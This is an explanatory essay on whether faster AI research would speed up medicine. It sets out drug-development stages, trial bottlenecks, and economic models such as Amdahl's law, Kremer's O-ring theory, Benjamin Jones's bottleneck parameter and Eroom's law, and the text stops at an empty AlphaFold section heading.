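# Would faster AI research speed up medicine? The limits set by trials, manufacturing, industry and delivery

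## The question and the steps from a discovery to a treatment

Biomedical research is the study of how the body works and fails, and the search for ways to prevent and treat disease. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, including predicting the shapes of proteins, proposing new molecules, searching the literature and planning experiments. This increases research capacity, which is the amount of research that people, AI and laboratory equipment together can do in a given time. How much patients gain also depends on what happens after a discovery. A discovery becomes a treatment only after trials in people, manufacture at scale and delivery to the patients who need it, and faster research does not by itself speed up these steps.

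In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi discuss a model that the AI company Anthropic promised could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. If the whole process from idea to pharmacy sped up that much, it would take little more than a year instead of 10 to 15 years. Epstein and Niazi do not expect this to happen, because AI does little to shorten the work of proving that a medicine helps patients.

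If a drug spends four years in the laboratory and nine in trials and review, making the laboratory work ten times faster would cut the total from thirteen years to about nine and a half, a little over a quarter. This rough estimate leaves out other effects. Faster design may also give companies candidates that fail less often, so more treatments would arrive each year even if each still took nine years to test. AI might also help run the trials or make some of them unnecessary. But ten times as many candidates will not become ten times as many medicines without more patients, hospitals and factories to test and make them.

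### One drug, from target to pharmacy

Saloni Dattani and Jacob Trefethen tell the history of xanomeline-trospium, a medicine US regulators approved for schizophrenia in 2024, in *Will AI solve medicine?*, a 2025 episode of their podcast *Hard Drugs*. Its development was longer and less direct than most, which makes the separate steps easier to see.

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body whose activity researchers hope to change. The drug xanomeline targets muscarinic receptors, proteins on the surface of nerve cells, and researchers first tested it against Alzheimer's disease. In the 1990s they found that it did little to slow patients' mental decline. But the patients' hallucinations, delusions and agitation eased, which suggested that the drug might treat schizophrenia. Dattani uses this story to argue that people can find a drug without understanding the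 disease it treats.

The next step is to design a candidate, a molecule that reaches the target and acts on it strongly enough without affecting the rest of the body. AI has most visibly saved time at this step. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) cites the company Insilico Medicine, which reported finding a target for a lung-scarring disease and naming a candidate in 18 months. Xanomeline also acted on muscarinic receptors in the gut, and patients suffered vomiting and stomach pain, so its developers stopped work on it. Researchers later revived it by adding a second drug, trospium, which blocks the receptors outside the brain.

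Before anyone gives a candidate treatment to people, preclinical studies test its safety and effects in cells and animals (UK Academy of Medical Sciences, 2026). These tests screen candidates imperfectly, because animals often do not get the human form of a disease and cannot report symptoms such as hallucinations. For example, the effect that made xanomeline valuable was discovered in patients.

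Human trials then run in three phases. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a small group, often of healthy volunteers, mainly to check its safety and find a tolerable dose. In Phase II, they look for the first evidence that it helps patients. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group, often hundreds or thousands of people. Roughly half of candidates pass Phase I, about three in ten of those pass Phase II, and somewhat more than half of those pass Phase III.

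The success rate is the share of drug candidates entering human trials that regulators eventually approve. OpenAI puts it at 7.9 per cent, using data from 2011 to 2020. IQVIA's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* puts it at 10.8 per cent for 2023. IQVIA, a large clinical trial contractor, calculates its figure from the phases that drugs completed in that year alone.

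Most of the time goes into these trials. OpenAI gives a median of 8.3 years for the clinical development of an innovative drug, out of 12 to 15 years from research to approval. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years for 2025, which the company attributes to slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between them. There is no clear downward trend. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that IQVIA's figure was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024.

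The regulator's review is short by comparison. According to OpenAI, review time at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. OpenAI also puts the cost of developing each approved drug at about $2.6 billion, up from about $5 million in the 1960s. Such estimates include the money companies spent on failed candidates, so a low success rate raises the cost of each approved drug.

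Approval only permits a company to sell the medicine. The company must still make it in quantity and with consistent quality, doctors must prescribe it, insurers or governments must pay for it, and patients must take it. Xanomeline-trospium is easy to provide because both its ingredients are small molecules that patients swallow in a capsule. A gene therapy or an organ transplant is much harder to provide, and may need expert staff for every patient.

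The drug was approved about three decades after its first Alzheimer's tests. Part of that time passed before anyone thought of pairing it with trospium, and greater research capacity might have produced that idea sooner. Researchers would still have had to complete the trials of the combined drug.

### Basic terms

A small bakery can illustrate the terms economists use for limits like these. Flour and an oven are complements, which means that one input needs the other to be useful, as a vaccine needs refrigeration. If the bakery's only oven is always full, the oven is the bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits output, and hiring a second baker adds little. The owner can buy another oven or try substitution, which means replacing the scarce input with another or redesigning the product to need less of it, for instance by selling flatbreads that cook in a pan. A vaccine that keeps at room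 temperature is an example of substitution in medicine.

Throughput is the number of new treatments that reach patients each year, and delay is the time one treatment takes to get from discovery to patients. A bakery that adds a second oven sells twice as many loaves a day, but each loaf takes as long as before because the dough rises no faster. Throughput can improve while delay gets worse. IQVIA counted 69 new active substances that companies launched worldwide in 2023, and IQVIA (2026) counted 79 that reached patients in 2025, although the median development time was slightly longer that year. A higher success rate would also raise throughput without shortening any single trial.

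### Amodei and the returns to intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. Amodei runs Anthropic and has worked in biology and neuroscience. That period begins only when "powerful AI" exists, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that such AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further off. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs them through robots or human staff, and invents new methods, which is far more than a tool for analysing data.

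Amodei's central concept is the "marginal returns to intelligence". Economists ask how much more output one extra unit of labour or capital yields when the other inputs stay the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

Amodei names five limits on how much AI could speed up progress. The first is the time that experiments take, because cells and animals develop at fixed rates and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is that data may be missing, which intelligence cannot make up for. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The third is that some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only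 slightly further ahead than people can today. The fourth is human constraints, including legal requirements for clinical trials and reluctance to change habits. The fifth is physical laws, which are absolute. Amodei thinks the first three matter most in biology, with human constraints coming in at the trial stage.

These limits are tightest at the start, but he argues that intelligence "routes around" them over time. Researchers with powerful AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build instruments that collect the missing data. They might also help reform the trial system, set up new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy, or improve the science until trials become cheaper and less necessary. In the terms above, he expects a great deal of substitution, but he is unsure how fast and in what order it will happen.

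Amodei bases the figure of 50 to 100 years on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. CRISPR gene editing and genome sequencing are examples. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because talent appears to be the scarce input. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, successful projects often began as scrappy side efforts, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes in general. Many of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. He stops at tenfold because some experiments must follow others, and he is very sceptical that a century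 of progress could happen in a single year.

Amodei's forecast leaves room for the delay that trials cause. He dislikes the bureaucracy around trials, but he attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work, which need huge studies to show any effect. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 worked well and won approval in nine months. He allows about one year for a drug to go through the whole process, with a few rounds of trial and error and very many drugs in progress at once. Ruxandra Teslo replies in Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a better drug does not by itself make its trial faster. As for delivery, Amodei thinks that medicines generally do come into use once they are developed.

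If he is right, medicine would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths and new cases by 95 per cent or more, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He offers these as guesses. Some readers found them too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one objected that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stop improving near the level of the best humans. Amodei does expect AI to help build better AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish.

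### Mechanize and the size of the economy

*Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that the main obstacle lies outside medical research, in a world economy that is too small. Lifespans beyond 120 would require technologies such as nanomedicine that repairs cells molecule by molecule, or the regeneration of whole tissues. These would need suppliers of advanced materials and precision manufacturing that do not yet exist, and no medical research budget, however large, would create those industries by itself.

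Barnett and colleagues draw their evidence from history. MRI scanners had to wait for liquid helium, sensitive electronics and cheap computers, and penicillin had to wait for large-scale fermentation. Refrigeration developed to serve the food industry and only later made it possible to ship vaccines cold. They expect future treatments to also depend on infrastructure that other industries build for their own purposes.

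They conclude that medical AI, meaning AI built for or applied to biomedical research, is "necessary but insufficient", and that the larger gains would come from general automation, with AI and robots doing work across the whole economy, including building, manufacturing and transport. They see the size of the workforce as the most basic economic limit and think AI could overcome it, because a company can add copies of an AI as it adds machines and have them do the work of employees. But they say current systems are too unreliable and narrow for this, and that running more of them would bring incremental improvements at most.

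So they share Amodei's hope of radical medical progress but disagree with him about what AI has to do first. They also have a commercial stake in the answer, because all three write for Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI meant to automate software engineering. The essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job there.

### Trefethen and Dattani on what AI may ease

Trefethen and Dattani go through the process one step at a time. Their episode examines a claim by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI might help to cure all disease "within the next decade or so". Trefethen oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving before moving to lead life sciences at the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. The table gives the pair's judgements on each step.

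| Obstacle | What AI may ease | What AI may leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Protein design; new uses for existing drugs | Thin data on rare and neglected diseases |
| Laboratory and animal models | Simulated cells, still at an early stage | The need for experiments to check the simulations |
| Evidence that a drug works in people | Trial design; matching patients to trials | Large trials and years of waiting for outcomes |
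| Biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) | Pulling together existing research | Proof that changing the marker changes the disease |
| Safety | Models of liver metabolism and drug interactions | Large samples to detect rare harms; data that companies keep private |
| Manufacturing | Better use of small molecules that are already cheap to make | Expensive equipment and complex processes for new kinds of treatment |
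| Delivery | Advice on combining cheap existing drugs | Expert staff, health systems and insurance |
| Incentives | Little | Weak markets for antibiotics and for diseases of poor countries |
| Trust | Better information, if people believe it | Distrust of medicine, which could go either way |
| Ambition | Advice on what to attempt | Money and political will |

As a rough rule, AI helps most where data are plentiful, well organised and already checked, and least where someone has to collect new data, run a physical process or change a policy. Dattani and Trefethen also come close to the Mechanize position on one point. Trefethen thinks some new kinds of treatment will cost so much to provide that the economy must grow before most patients can have them.

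Neither expects all disease to be cured in a decade. Dattani is less certain how much AI will contribute. Trefethen calls himself more optimistic than the average scientist and thinks that AI agents working as scientists could bring progress that is very hard to predict, though manufacturing, delivery and poor incentives would still be obstacles. In *AI for Alzheimer's* (2026), which announced plans for more than $100 million in grants, he called the disease a good fit for AI because so many causes interact in it. Researchers have tested over 100 drugs against it in trials since 2000, and almost all have failed. Trefethen expects molecules designed with AI to succeed more often over time but does not expect prevention and treatment to arrive "suddenly".

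## Economic models of research with a scarce input

Economists and engineers have several formulas for what happens when one input to a process becomes abundant while the others stay scarce. An example with invented numbers makes them easier to follow.

### A worked example

Suppose every drug takes four years in the laboratory and eight in trials and approval. If AI made the laboratory work instant, the total would fall from twelve years to eight. A tenfold speedup in the laboratory would already cut it to 8.4 years, less than five months longer.

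If 100 drug candidates enter trials each year and 10 per cent succeed, patients get ten new drugs a year. If AI raised the supply to 1,000 candidates a year, patients would still get ten if there were only enough patients and hospitals to test 100. If AI instead doubled the success rate to 20 per cent, the same 100 candidates would yield twenty drugs.

Faster research can therefore help by shortening the delay for each drug, putting more candidates through trials, or improving the quality of those candidates. More trial places and better candidates both increase the number of new drugs each year, but better candidates do so without requiring more patients. Cutting the delay by four years puts patients 40 drugs ahead of where they would have been, and the lead stays at 40, whereas doubling the success rate puts them ten further ahead every year.

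The four-year saving also depends on spare capacity in the trials. With 100 candidates a year and four years of work on each, the laboratories hold 400 unfinished candidates at any time. Instant research would finish all of them at once. If companies tested them in order of arrival, each new candidate would spend four years in a queue instead of in the laboratory, and its delay would still be twelve years.

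Companies would rather test the best candidates first, if they could identify them. Suppose AI also provides a screening test that keeps 80 per cent of the candidates that would succeed and 30 per cent of those that would fail. From 1,000 candidates it keeps 80 good ones and 270 bad ones. Nearly 23 per cent of these would succeed, so the 100 trial places now yield about 23 drugs. From the original 100 candidates, the same test keeps eight good ones and 27 bad ones, so patients get eight drugs instead of ten and 65 trial places go unused. Extra candidates and the screening test are complements, because together they more than double the output, while extra candidates alone add nothing and the test alone loses two drugs a year.

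### Amdahl's law and the O-ring theory

Delays add up, so Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, applies to them. It comes from Amdahl (1967), *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, a paper on computers with many processors. If a fraction f of a job cannot go any faster and the rest runs P times as fast, the speed-up of the whole job is 1/(f + (1 − f)/P), which can never exceed 1/f. In the drug example, f is eight years out of twelve, so the limit is 1.5.

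Computer engineers later objected that Amdahl's law assumes the size of the job is fixed. People who get a machine with a thousand processors usually give it a bigger problem. Laboratories might similarly use instant research to study diseases they now leave alone, instead of finishing current projects sooner. That would benefit patients, but the additional drug candidates would need trial places too.

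The standard economic model in which success rates multiply comes from Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The theory is named after the seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, though they were only one kind among its thousands of components. Kremer describes production as a series of tasks and gives each worker a quality q, the average share of the product's value that survives the worker's task. Expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. With ten tasks at 0.95 each, the product keeps about 60 per cent of its full value, and perfecting one of the tasks raises that only to 63 per cent.

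Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good chef. Improving one task is worth more when the others are done well, because a mistake in it would destroy more value.

Drug trials fit this pattern closely. A candidate has to pass all three phases, so the overall success rate is the three pass rates multiplied together. If AI doubled the Phase II rate from three in ten to six in ten, twice as many candidates would win approval, even if nothing else changed. Amdahl's law allows a much smaller gain from a faster laboratory. But even a perfect Phase II pass rate would raise approvals only a little more than threefold, and any further gain would have to come from the other phases.

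In another version of the model, workers do the tasks in sequence and a mistake destroys all the earlier work. Kremer shows that the most reliable workers then end up at the later stages, where a mistake wastes more. A drug that fails in Phase III wastes all the money its developers have spent on it, so they gain a lot from any method that identifies a candidate that will fail before that phase begins.

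In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026), the economist Alex Oettl models the productivity of research as a whole as the product of four factors, one each for generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. Doubling the factor for ideas doubles total productivity, even if testing doesn't improve. In the worked example, this holds if the better ideas raise the success rate, but not if they only lengthen the queue for trials.

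### Benjamin Jones's model

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones, presents a model that covers this whole range of cases with a single adjustable number. Jones opens the paper with Amodei's remark about the marginal returns to intelligence and sets out to calculate those returns.

Jones starts with an outcome to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer, and treats the research towards it as a long list of tasks. For a cancer drug, these would include finding a mutation, working out a protein's structure and testing compounds in cells, animals and people. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, do some of the tasks, and people do the rest. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress, and it uses a machine only where that costs less than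 a person for the same output.

Three quantities then determine what AI can add: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the bottleneck parameter θ, which says how far strong performance on some tasks can make up for weak performance on others. In the model θ sets the kind of average that turns the output of the separate tasks into overall progress:

progress ∝ [average of (task output)^θ]^(1/θ)

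For two tasks with outputs of 1 and 100, setting θ to 1 gives the ordinary average, 50.5, and the strong task makes up for the weak one. As θ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric average, 10, which behaves like Kremer's multiplied tasks. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic average, just under 2, which corresponds to Amdahl's law. As θ falls further, the result approaches 1, the output of the weaker task. Benjamin Jones assumes that θ is below zero. In his 2026 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development*, he pointed out that the harmonic average of one and infinity is two, and concluded that a bottleneck keeps the result finite even when the output of the other task is infinite.

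In the model, the answer to Amodei's question for small improvements is that making machines 1 per cent more productive speeds up progress by 1 per cent times the share of the research budget spent on machines. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in US and OECD figures, so Jones often uses one-third as the share for machines. A 1 per cent improvement then speeds up progress by about a third of a per cent. The return falls as machines get better, because the laboratory then spends a smaller share of its budget on them.

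Large improvements need the full formula. Let s be the share of the budget that goes on machines at the start, γ the share of tasks that machines do at the start, λ the number of times better the machines become, and ρ the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. Then

speed-up = [s × λ^(−b) × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

If the machines become infinitely good, the first term disappears, leaving only the share of the original budget that went to tasks AI has not taken over. At θ = −1, the speed-up is then 1 divided by the square of that share. The table starts from a machine share of one-third. The figures for θ = −1 are Jones's, and the figures for stronger and weaker bottlenecks come from the same formula.

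| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | Share of original budget spent on all other tasks | Speed-up at θ = −3 | Speed-up at θ = −1 | Speed-up at θ = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.3 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| All of the machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.7 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| All of the machine tasks and 25% of the human tasks | 1/2 | 2.5 | 4 | 8 |
| All of the machine tasks and 90% of the human tasks | 1/15 | 37 | 225 | 3,375 |

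Jones includes the case of half the machine tasks because much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, electricity and laboratory equipment, which no amount of intelligence can replace.

The square comes from two equal gains. In the case of 2.25, perfect machines remove the third of the difficulty that came from machine tasks, which alone makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory also no longer pays for those tasks, so it can spend 50 per cent more on the human ones, which gives another factor of 1.5. That second gain exists only if money can buy more of the scarce input at the same price. Jones takes wages and prices as given because research is only around 3 per cent of the economy. This is reasonable for laboratory staff, but much less so for people with a rare disease who are willing to join a trial. If their number is fixed, the speed-up is limited to 1.5.

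Very good machines bring the speed-up close to these limits. With the same starting share and θ = −1, machines that are ten times better speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and machines that are a hundred times better by a factor of about two. Automating more tasks adds more to progress, but only if the machines are good. If machines do half of the tasks today and then take over the rest without getting any better, progress again speeds up by a factor of 2.25.

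Jones then calculates that, at θ = −1, a tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over roughly half of the tasks that human researchers now do, however intelligent it was. If AI did 60 per cent of those tasks, it would need to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines, and if it did 80 per cent, about ten times. Amodei also predicts roughly a tenfold acceleration. Jones replies that a data centre full of geniuses will not produce one if more than half of the human research tasks cannot be done inside a computer. But Amodei's "virtual biologist" runs experiments through robots and human staff, so it might well count as doing more than half. Jones and Amodei disagree more about how much of the work AI will be able to do than about how intelligent it will become.

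The answer also varies by field. Jones expects that a superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because the work is almost entirely thinking. Drug development requires a lot of experimental work, so the speedup there may be modest. In his talk, Jones called AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, a huge achievement that will help but will not make the discovery of cancer medicines ten times faster, because so many experimental steps come after the structure is predicted.

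#### Many diseases and many organs

Health adds another layer of bottlenecks because people depend on several organs at once, and healthy organs can't make up for one that fails. Jones concludes that a large increase in healthy lifespan would need progress against cancer, heart disease, stroke, dementia, diabetes, lung disease and other diseases. So the averaging happens twice, once over the tasks within each research programme and again over the programmes.

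Suppose AI speeds up research tenfold on half of the major diseases and leaves the other half unchanged. If the harmonic average also applies across diseases, overall progress is only about 1.8 times as fast. This result concerns lifespan and is a much weaker guide to the value of any single treatment. A cure for one cancer is worth a great deal to the people who have it, regardless of progress on dementia.

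All these figures describe the initial speed-up. Jones adds a parameter for whether progress makes the next advance easier or harder. If each further percentage gain is harder than the last, the long-run effect is smaller than the initial one. Evidence suggests that this is the case for economic growth and computer chips, and the rising cost of each approved drug since the 1960s suggests it may be for medicine too. Small accelerations still matter if they last. Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent, people would be about 50 times richer in 150 years.

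### Weak links in the whole economy

Some of the scarce inputs to medicine come from outside research, so the same question arises for the economy as a whole. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Tonetti address it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, too, output depends on many tasks that are all necessary, and the scarce ones are called weak links. They measure bottleneck strength by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which runs from zero, where one task cannot make up for another at all, to one, where the weak-link effect disappears. Benjamin Jones's θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 1/2. Charles Jones and Tonetti use a stronger bottleneck, σ = 0.3, or a θ of about −2.3.

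Jones and Tonetti's clearest example is software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy. If AI did everything that software now does, infinitely well and at no cost, national output would rise by about 2 per cent at σ = 1/2 and by less than 1 per cent at σ = 0.3. If AI were infinitely productive in cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by half at σ = 1/2 and by a little under a fifth at σ = 0.3. For the same share and σ = 1/2, Benjamin Jones's formula gives a 2.25-fold increase rather than a 1.5-fold one, because the laboratory in his model moves its savings to the remaining tasks, while Jones and Tonetti hold everything else in the economy fixed.

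There is some evidence that bottlenecks are this strong. If computing could easily replace other inputs, the share of income spent on it should grow as it gets cheaper. But the share of US business income that goes to computers and related technology peaked at about 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 per cent, even though computers have become far more powerful and widespread. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has not risen in proportion.

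Past growth came mainly from giving machines new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for new tasks, 87 per cent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Benjamin Jones similarly concludes that in research, the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

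They simulate a future economy in which automation produces new ideas and the ideas lead to more automation, using two sets of assumptions. In the first, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes mathematically infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If they do, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. The authors describe the numbers as preliminary. In slides for a talk in May 2026, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones put growth in the fast case at about 13 per cent by 2040.

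The range of simulation results is too wide to settle whether medicine has to wait for a larger economy, as Barnett and colleagues argue. If they are right, medicine will be waiting for most of this century in the slow simulation, while in the fast one the industries it needs could exist within two or three decades.

### How well the models fit the evidence

The results depend heavily on θ, as the table shows, and the main estimate of θ comes from human research teams. Benjamin Jones takes it from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on how the output of these teams varied with their members. They analysed hundreds of scientific and technical fields separately, found θ below zero in all of them, and estimated it at about −1 for the typical field. This is good evidence that a weak member holds a team back. Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines, and they may. But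 researchers differ much less from one another than people do from computers, so he is extending the estimate far beyond the data.

Jones's evidence about machines is more informal. Statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but he sees no sign that the understanding of economics has advanced ten times faster since the software arrived, though he admits that such progress is hard to measure. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye almost without limit, yet astronomers still struggle with dark matter and doctors with many diseases.

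The steady rate of progress in these examples may also mean that the new tools were extremely valuable but only just made up for problems getting harder as researchers solved the easier ones. Charles Jones raises this possibility for the economy as a whole, where electricity, engines and the internet may have kept growth from slowing. If this is also true of these examples, we can learn little about θ from their steady progress.

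Benjamin Jones proposes a better, more direct test, which would break a real research project into its separate tasks, vary how well AI or people do each one, and measure how the result changes. He points to PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark that divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks for AI systems. An equivalent for drug development would be far more expensive, because the final tasks are trials in people.

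A formula with a fixed list of tasks suits the next few years better than the next few decades, because people can redesign the process. A laboratory that cannot get enough of one input this year may find a method that does without it within ten years. Charles Jones and Tonetti allow for part of this in their model, where companies can replace labour with machines more easily once the set of automated tasks has time to change, so σ understates how much substitution is possible in the long run. Amodei's claim that intelligence "routes around" obstacles concerns this longer period, and a low θ measured today does not refute it.

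New tools can also create new research tasks for people, even as they take over existing ones. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers took over enormous calculations but people still do a large share of the important research tasks.

The sharpest criticism is of the assumed pace of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to Charles Jones and Tonetti, points out that in their model new ideas improve all tasks through one common stock of knowledge. In practice, companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, because fixing those would bring the largest profits. The reply also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, meaning labour that companies can increase through investment, as they do with machines. It questions whether relationships calibrated on decades of data still hold once AI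 helps scientists find and combine earlier work. It offers these as suggestions and concedes that extensions are vastly easier to propose than to build into a working model.

Jones and Tonetti's data leave room for doubt, since most of their industry figures end in 2017, before AI agents existed. They also had no direct measure of how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. Halving the estimated rate of automation lowers their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people in American business from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. They expect people to keep doing some tasks, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, for at least several decades. If capable general-purpose robots arrived around 2030, most of these weak links would disappear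 much earlier, and constraints such as energy supply, rather than labour, would limit growth.

These objections are stronger for the economy as a whole than for drug trials. In Jones and Tonetti's model the scarce input is human labour, and digital workers and robots could supply more labour. In a trial, AI could do much of the work of recruiting patients, collecting data and writing reports. But the trial also needs patients who have the disease and enough time to see whether they get better, and more digital workers would supply neither. Research aimed at these limits could still help by finding ways to learn more from each patient or to get a reliable answer sooner.

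## Discovery: what faster research has produced so far

Long before modern AI, several tasks in drug discovery became hundreds or thousands of times faster. In the 1980s and 1990s chemists learned to make many related molecules at once, and the number one chemist could produce in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. The cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Working out a protein's structure with X-rays takes about a thousandth of the labour it took in the 1960s, and DNA sequencing is more than a billion times faster than in the 1970s. The number of new medicines did not rise sharply over these decades, which suggests that speeding up single tasks is not enough.

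### Eroom's law

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, contrast these gains with a long decline in the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending. After inflation, that number halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. Jack Scannell and colleagues had named the trend Eroom's law in 2012, in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes how computer chips keep getting more powerful for the same price.

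The FDA kept approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, while the industry spent more and more to produce them.

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. A new drug has to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap older drugs, which Scannell and colleagues called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Regulators became more cautious. Companies with rising profits added staff and projects too freely. They also overestimated how much basic science and mass screening would improve a drug's chances in trials.

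In a later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell gives most weight to the stock of old drugs. Generics, the cheap copies that other companies sell after a patent expires, have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90 per cent now. A company has little to gain from a slightly better antidepressant, so it turns to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has failed most often. Scannell and Bosley are less convinced by the common explanation that earlier researchers picked the "low-hanging fruit". People who offer it rarely specify what made the old discoveries easy, and they tend to judge that ease by the same efficiency figures they are trying to explain.

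The number of drugs per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and has since risen, though by much less than it fell. Approvals have roughly doubled over the same period. Scannell links the recovery to genetics. When a single faulty gene causes a rare disease, researchers can identify the patients who have it and build a laboratory model with the same fault. Drugs for these diseases succeed more often, but fewer patients can use each one. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes matter less.

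Spending per drug might have risen even more without the faster tools, so Eroom's law does not prove that they were useless. Approvals are also a crude measure, because an mRNA vaccine that protected billions of people counts the same as a drug that adds a few weeks of life. But the history is strong evidence against expecting a thousandfold gain in one task to bring a similar gain in medicines.

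### Better tests or more compounds

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to explain how so much extra screening could achieve so little. Each compound in the model has one score for how well it does in a laboratory test and another for how well it would do in patients. Both scores follow a bell curve. The correlation between them, ρ, measures the test's "predictive validity". At ρ = 1 the test ranks compounds exactly as trials in patients would, and at ρ = 0 it does no better than chance. In the model, a company takes only the compounds with the highest laboratory scores into trials.

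Screening more compounds lets the company be more selective. But if the test is poor, even a very high score only weakly predicts how a compound will do in patients. The table shows what share of the chosen compounds would work in patients, using Scannell and Bosley's formula and assuming that 1 per cent of all compounds would work.

| Correlation between test and patients (ρ) | Company keeps the best 1 in 1,000 | Company keeps the best 1 in 10,000 |
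|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 does slightly more good than screening ten times as many compounds. When the correlation is only 0.1, the extra screening achieves almost nothing. Scannell and Bosley find that a gain of 0.1 beats a tenfold increase in screening across much of the range they examine, and can sometimes offset a hundredfold change in the number of compounds screened. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise, if they could measure it at all.

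Running several mediocre tests in a row does not solve the problem. In one of their examples, a tenth of the compounds are good and each test passes the top-scoring tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good compound for every 14 screened. Three tests with correlations of 0.6 find only one for every 70, because they wrongly reject many good compounds. A larger share of the compounds they pass are also bad.

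Scannell and Bosley think this also explains part of Eroom's law. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted results in people well, so they led to good drugs. Those drugs became cheap generics, and companies lost interest in both the diseases and the models. The models still in commercial use are therefore often ones that predict poorly and so never lead to a drug that would make them unnecessary. Scannell adds that companies have little reason to invest in better models, because once a trial shows that a new approach works, competitors can copy it without paying for the model. As of 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on results from models that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate.

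The arithmetic is sound, but the historical account is a hypothesis. Researchers have rarely measured these correlations directly, because companies do not test the compounds they reject in patients and so never learn how they would have performed. The model is still useful for judging AI. Designing molecules faster mainly moves a company to the right in the table, and predicting human results better moves it down.

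### AlphaFold and the growing backlog

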